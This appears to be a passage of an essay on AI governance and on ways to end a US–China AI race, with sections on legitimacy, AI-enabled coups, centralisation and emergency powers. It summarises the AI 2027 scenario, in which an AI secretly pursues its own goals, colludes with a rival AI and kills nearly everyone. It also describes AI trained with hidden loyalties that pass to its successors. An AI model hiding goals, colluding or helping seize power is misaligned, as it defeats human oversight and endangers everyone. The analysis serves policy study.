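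So far the companies have agreed to be checked, but not to slow down. On 29 September 2026 they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors might find that a company was taking too much risk, but these steps alone would not make it wait.

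Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf asked in September whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares based on a possible $30 trillion market while its chief executive was offering to set the pace.

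Sacks's objection fits some of the rules better than others. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million. That is at most a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but a tenth of the cost for a smaller competitor that spent $250 million. A waiting period for models well ahead of existing ones has the opposite effect, because it delays the leader most and gives followers time to catch up. A shared limit on ability would do the same, because the leader would reach it first.

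The essay also shows that most safety rules would barely shorten the American lead. Its author assumes that the rules states were then passing would add 1% to training costs, and that audits and chip tracking would add another 1%. By the essay's estimate, ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years, so a 2% rise in costs would shorten the lead by only about three to six days. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to reject testing and audits. It is a better reason to worry about rules that make companies wait, though those are also the rules that would give safety researchers more time.

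### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a winner that has to decide whether to use its lead to make its AI safer. OpenBrain, an American company, uses AI to do most of its research. Its staff find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working towards goals of its own. The evidence is not conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. A small committee of company leaders and government officials makes the decision, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice.

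| What the winner has to do | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to an unclear warning | Applies quick fixes until the signs disappear | Isolates Agent-4 and investigates |
| Replace an AI it can't trust | Lets Agent-4 design its successor | Builds new systems whose reasoning people can read |
| Stay ahead in the meantime | Never slows down | Gets its American rivals' compute from the government |
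| Deal with the Chinese AI | The two AIs make a false peace | The American AI strikes a bargain with it |

In the race ending, the AIs kill nearly everyone once they no longer need people. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain solves alignment within months and humanity survives.

The story is fiction, so it can't show how likely either ending is, but events have made its timing more plausible. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate is right, AI's speedup of Anthropic's research is about five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

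The slowdown ending also requires a lot of luck. The warning has to come before Agent-4 can hide or escape, and a few months of work have to be enough to align its successors. If the researchers had needed three years, the same decision would only have let the Chinese company take the lead. Even then, the company could not have stayed ahead without a government willing to take compute from its competitors. By the end, the committee that made the decision controls the most powerful AI.

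## Legitimacy and the danger of concentrated power

Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee controls the AI, and people outside the committee could ask what gives it the right to decide their future. Political philosophers call an authority legitimate if it has a right to rule that the people it affects have reason to accept.

A government can act legally without being legitimate, as South Africa's did when it enforced apartheid. Good results don't make a ruler legitimate either, so someone who seized power and then cured cancer would still have no right to govern. Obedience doesn't prove legitimacy, since people often obey a ruler only because it is dangerous to resist.

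Philosophers disagree about what gives people reason to accept an authority, but most would want to put four questions to any plan for ending an AI race:

1. Consent or representation: have the people affected agreed to the plan, either directly or through someone they can vote out?
2. Limits on power: can anyone outside the plan stop those in charge from abusing it?
3. Reversibility: can people change or end the arrangement later without a war?
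4. Fair benefits: do those who bear the risks get a fair share of the gains?

A foreign occupier that shared its technology generously would pass the fourth test and fail the first.

The second and third tests protect people from domination, which means being exposed to someone else's unchecked power. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political thought, which began in ancient Rome. Writers in that tradition, such as the philosopher Philip Pettit, give the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may never use the whip, but he could start at any time, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. If one company controlled the only superintelligence, everyone else might depend on its goodwill in the same way, however kind the company was.

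In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Elon Musk not to give the company a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to", according to an essay in Reason (2026). They objected to the structure, whatever Musk intended. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AI, makes the same point using the Roman Republic. The Greek scholar Polybius thought the republic was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each block the others, not simply because Romans were virtuous.

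Companies cannot supply such checks by behaving well. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, praises Anthropic for resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has. But it argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". The article also describes a model that kept processing targets after a government-wide ban because it was too integrated into classified systems to remove. A legal power to end an arrangement therefore does not always make it reversible.

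### How the winner could end self-government at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning an AI race could destroy democracy in the winning country, though governments usually justify racing by the need to protect democracy from a foreign rival. AI that could overpower foreign armies would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home. A race increases this danger because the government has to develop the AI quickly and secretly, without public debate. The Manhattan Project is a precedent for such secrecy. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

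*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the fullest account of how someone might seize power with AI. It starts from the fact that even dictators have needed other people's cooperation. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, legislators got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. An army of drones and robots that obeyed only the president would not have held back. If AI also did the work of police officers and civil servants, a ruler would need hardly anyone's cooperation.

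An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. A company's chief executive, or a few engineers, could train it to serve customers normally but to help one person take power when the chance came. If that AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and some of those successors might control weapons. The plot could go unnoticed for years, because researchers still have no reliable way to detect hidden goals in an AI.

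A small group might also have AI that nobody else could use. The group could run huge numbers of copies to plan a coup, hack its opponents, design weapons and spread propaganda. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to take over. The AI defeats any troops the president sends to capture the data centres, and DARPA can refuse if Congress orders it to hand the AI over. The example assumes that the AI is already stronger than the army. Until it is, a plotter would still need other people, any of whom might reveal the plot.

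The plotter would also have to trust the AI. One reader of Davidson and colleagues' work objected that a coup of this kind would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters could not easily use people to control it. But good alignment does not remove the danger of a coup, because an AI that reliably does what it is told is a better tool for one unless someone has also taught it to refuse.

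Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards against each of these routes to power:

- AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, and military AI should obey the law instead of any one official. Governments should buy it from several suppliers.
- Outside experts should examine models for hidden loyalties, and companies should protect the training process from their own staff as well as from spies.
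- Several independent bodies, such as the legislature, the courts and rival companies, should have access to the most capable AI. Developers should also tell the public what their systems can do and how they use them internally.

Several independent checks are more effective than one. If each auditor has a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty in an AI, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will find it, provided that they do not all use the same flawed method. A rule that AI must obey the law gives limited protection, because many modern autocrats have changed the law step by step instead of breaking it. The government would also have to enforce most of these safeguards, and its leader is one of the people they are meant to restrain.

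Security measures can add to the danger of concentrated power if they put one agency in charge of everything. In *Locked Down*, Leicht therefore wants to divide responsibility between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and the legislature, and between the government and outsiders.

Spreading power also has dangers. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies live in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a society out of this corridor on either side, by giving the state powerful tools for surveillance and control or by making private groups so powerful that the state loses its authority.

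### One Western project or several

Some people who want to end the race between American companies would merge them into one national or allied project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the arguments on both sides. A merger would remove most of the pressure that Western developers put on each other to hurry. But regulation could remove some of it too, and competition gives companies a reason to expose flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research.

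The effect on the race with China is less clear. A single project could pool the West's chips, gain a longer lead and perhaps use that lead to slow down. But China might merge its own companies in response, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it harder to pause it at the crucial moment.

One project would be easier to defend against spies than several, though China would try harder to infiltrate it. More projects also mean more chances to build a misaligned AI. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the risk would be 10% with one project and 41% with five. The difference would be smaller if they all relied on the same safety methods, or if the first AGI prevented the others from being finished.

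Forethought is most worried about concentrated power. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise to notice wrongdoing. It would also have no commercial reason to sell its best AI, so the rest of the world would fall further behind it. And it would probably be closer to the government, because a president could give one project more attention than each of five.

Rules could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could forbid the project to lobby or invest in media companies. But a monopoly would share its AI only as long as the rules lasted, because it would not need to share to survive, as a company with competitors does. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, but thinks nobody should be confident either way.

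The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state is already good at that. This is a better argument about what the winner would have left to defend than about speed, since it does not show that several projects would reach AGI sooner than one. The article accepts that some abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, are too dangerous to give to strangers.

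The number of projects does not determine how many people control them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that several countries jointly run a single project with a worldwide monopoly. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of commercial satellites, and one of its main purposes would be to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Such a project could pass the first two tests better than five American companies that answered only to their shareholders and one government.

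### The strongest case for concentrated power

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, which stands for inventions that do good, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The government might have banned nuclear physics, but scientists would have guessed the reason and somebody would have talked. It might have confiscated all the glass, but only after several cities had been destroyed. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom thinks this was luck.

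His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

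- States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every small group from committing a terrible crime.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If only one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them.

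Bostrom argues that changing people's motives would help little, because a single fanatic might be enough to carry out an attack. That leaves much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. An extreme form of policing would make everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

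An AI race is mainly a global governance problem as long as only a few companies and states can build dangerous AI. It would also become a policing problem if better algorithms eventually let small groups build it on ordinary computers. Bostrom's hypothesis does not require everyone to share in governing. He writes that one superpower would meet its requirements if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else.

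He also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. International agreements can take decades and a reliable surveillance system would take years, but a new discovery might leave only days to respond. The world might therefore have to build these powers in advance and keep most of them in reserve.

Bostrom does not claim to have shown that anyone should do this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he has left out most of the opposing arguments, but he mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

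These dangers can outweigh the benefit even if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a world authority would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 2%, but had a 25% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. It would be worth creating only if such a tyranny were less than 72% as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone who fears tyranny nearly as much as extinction could accept the hypothesis and still oppose the authority.

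The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns about the costs of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's urn also makes invention look more random than it is. As he acknowledges, researchers can often tell in advance that a line of work is dangerous, so governments can slow that work and speed up defences against it. Governments can also protect particular weak points. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Controls on advanced chips work in a similar way and require far less power than watching everyone.

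### Binding power instead of concentrating it

The political scientist Daniel Deudney gives a republican answer to this problem in *Bounding Power* (reviewed in Inoguchi 2008). He argues that people are unsafe when nobody restrains their neighbours and also when nobody restrains their ruler, and that the remedy for both is a system whose parts restrain each other. His main example is the early United States, where the states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own governments and militias so that the federal government could not dominate them.

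Deudney and Devanshu Singh's essay *Bounding Superpowers* (2024) applies these ideas to superintelligence, treating control of it as a problem of public safety and constitutional design. Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Singh's view that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If they are right, courts and elections would restrain its owner only as long as the owner allowed it. A republican would therefore want to impose limits before anyone builds such a system, while governments, companies and citizens can still stop each other.

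Republicans can agree with Bostrom that the present disorder is too dangerous, but they would disagree that a single dominant power is an acceptable way out. A republican version of global governance might give an international body one narrow task, such as controlling large data centres, and require several governments to agree before it used force. A body that needs many approvals may act too late. Some mistakes would also get through, which matters much more if one secret project can kill everyone than if the danger builds up gradually.

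Any system of checks also depends on people understanding the decisions being checked. Legislators and judges can restrain a general or a minister because they understand roughly what that person is doing. If AI makes decisions for reasons that nobody can follow, people may keep the right to object without knowing when to use it. This is a reason to prefer AI whose reasoning people can read, even if it performs somewhat worse.

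### Selling shares in AGI to the world

Six years after his paper on the urn, Bostrom proposed a less centralised arrangement, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the company. A foreign country might be allowed to own up to 20% of the company.

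The proposal relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any institution governments might design for AGI. It would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company's independence. China could share in the profits and vote at meetings, which might make it a little less willing to take risks in a race. If the United States broke its promises, other countries could seize the data centres on their territory.

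Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so a project that belonged equally to all of them and to nobody else would score 0.96. The world's shareholdings score about 0.90 to 0.92, so selling shares would be slightly more equal, and taxes would spread the profits further.

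These figures describe ownership, but control may be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares carry 1,000, so founders with 1% of the shares would have 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely. People in poor countries would have very little influence either way. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but doubts that they would have more under a realistic alternative.

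Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and is not strongly convinced of it. Selling shares would not by itself end a race, because companies that sold them would still compete with each other. Having only one company would end the race, but its government would have to help it hold back competitors, which would bring back the danger of a monopoly.

### Four ways of ending a race, four tests

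Each path has many versions, so the table describes what is typical.

| Path | Consent or representation | Limits on power | Reversibility | Fair benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied coalition | Only the members' voters | Members can check each other, but outsiders lose their leverage | Easy to leave at first, hard to undo once the lead is decisive | Outsiders get what the coalition offers |
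| Deal between rivals | Two governments, one of which faces no competitive elections | Each rival checks the other | Either can leave, but the race may restart | Depends on the terms |
| Deterrence | None | Fear of attack restrains both sides | Ends when the threats end, but a war would be irreversible | None beyond a possible delay |
| Unilateral action | None | Only what the actor imposes on itself | Probably none | Whatever the actor chooses |

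A coalition of the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia would represent about 14% of the world's people. It would be more legitimate if other countries helped write the rules and could join on the same terms. If it gained overwhelming power before offering membership, no country could safely refuse, which would make it less legitimate.

A deal between the United States and China limits power best, since neither could easily use AI to dominate the other. But the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, and they could agree to dominate everyone else. The deal could also strengthen both governments against their own citizens, as the argument over surveillance in Plan A shows. Other countries would have a better reason to accept it if they had their own inspectors and votes.

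Deterrence involves no claim to a right to rule anybody, so the lack of consent matters less than it does for the other paths. People who live near a data centre or depend on its power supply would still bear risks they had not agreed to. Unilateral action fails every test unless the actor chooses to pass some of them, and even then it is still domination, because the actor could choose otherwise.

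### Acting without consent in an emergency

Suppose a company learned that a competitor would release an uncontrollable AI within days, and that only the company could prevent it. The emergency might excuse one drastic act without giving the company a right to rule afterwards. Similarly, most people think a stranger may break down a door to save someone from a fire, but the stranger doesn't gain ownership of the house by doing so.

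Even the excuse would apply only if the danger were close, the evidence were strong enough to convince outsiders, and every less drastic measure were too slow. The company could disable the dangerous system, but it could not also shut down harmless competitors or replace a government. Afterwards it would have to publish its evidence, let others judge what it did, compensate people it had harmed and give up the power it had used.

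The last of these would be the hardest to guarantee. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for centuries they stepped down as required. Those dictators depended on citizens and soldiers who could stop obeying them, but the owner of a superintelligence might depend on nobody. A promise to step down would then be worth little unless someone else could enforce it.

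Modern constitutions often prevent the person who holds emergency powers from deciding whether to extend them. In South Africa, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs a 60% majority. Something similar may be possible for AI. In his paper on investment, Bostrom mentions a mechanism that would let a set number of parties jointly disable critical AI hardware remotely. If any six of ten countries could do this, the company could not keep its emergency powers against their will. But engineers would have to build the mechanism before the emergency.

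Bostrom's argument about timing supports early action, but it also weakens the excuse for acting without consent. If building the power to stop a dangerous AI takes years, there are also years in which to ask for consent. A company or state that spent those years preparing in secret could not honestly claim that it had no time to ask, and its plans would frighten its rivals in the way Critch described. It would have a better excuse if it had asked and a few governments had blocked an agreement that most of the world wanted.

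Fear can also make people accept too much. Bostrom imagines a world where atomic bombs are easy to make, and expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Support given in such a panic is a poor basis for a permanent institution, which is another reason for emergency powers to expire.

### What the public wants

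Most Americans would like AI to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data, which reports that poll in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

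Opinion outside the United States is more varied. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The majority of Americans who want to slow AI down therefore cannot speak for people in other countries who may be hoping for better medicine or faster growth.

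These polls are evidence against the claim that the public demands a race, but they do not show that the public consents to any particular way of ending one. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a treaty with China, or might want to slow China down while American companies continue. They might also change their mind on learning that a treaty would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Answering a poll also does not give anyone authority, and people cannot withdraw their answers if a government misuses them.

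Consent requires a definite proposal and a way to refuse it. If an American president submitted an agreement with China as a treaty, two thirds of the senators present would have to approve it, and voters could later remove senators whose decision they opposed. Chinese citizens would have no comparable vote, and citizens of other countries would have a say only if their governments were asked to join.
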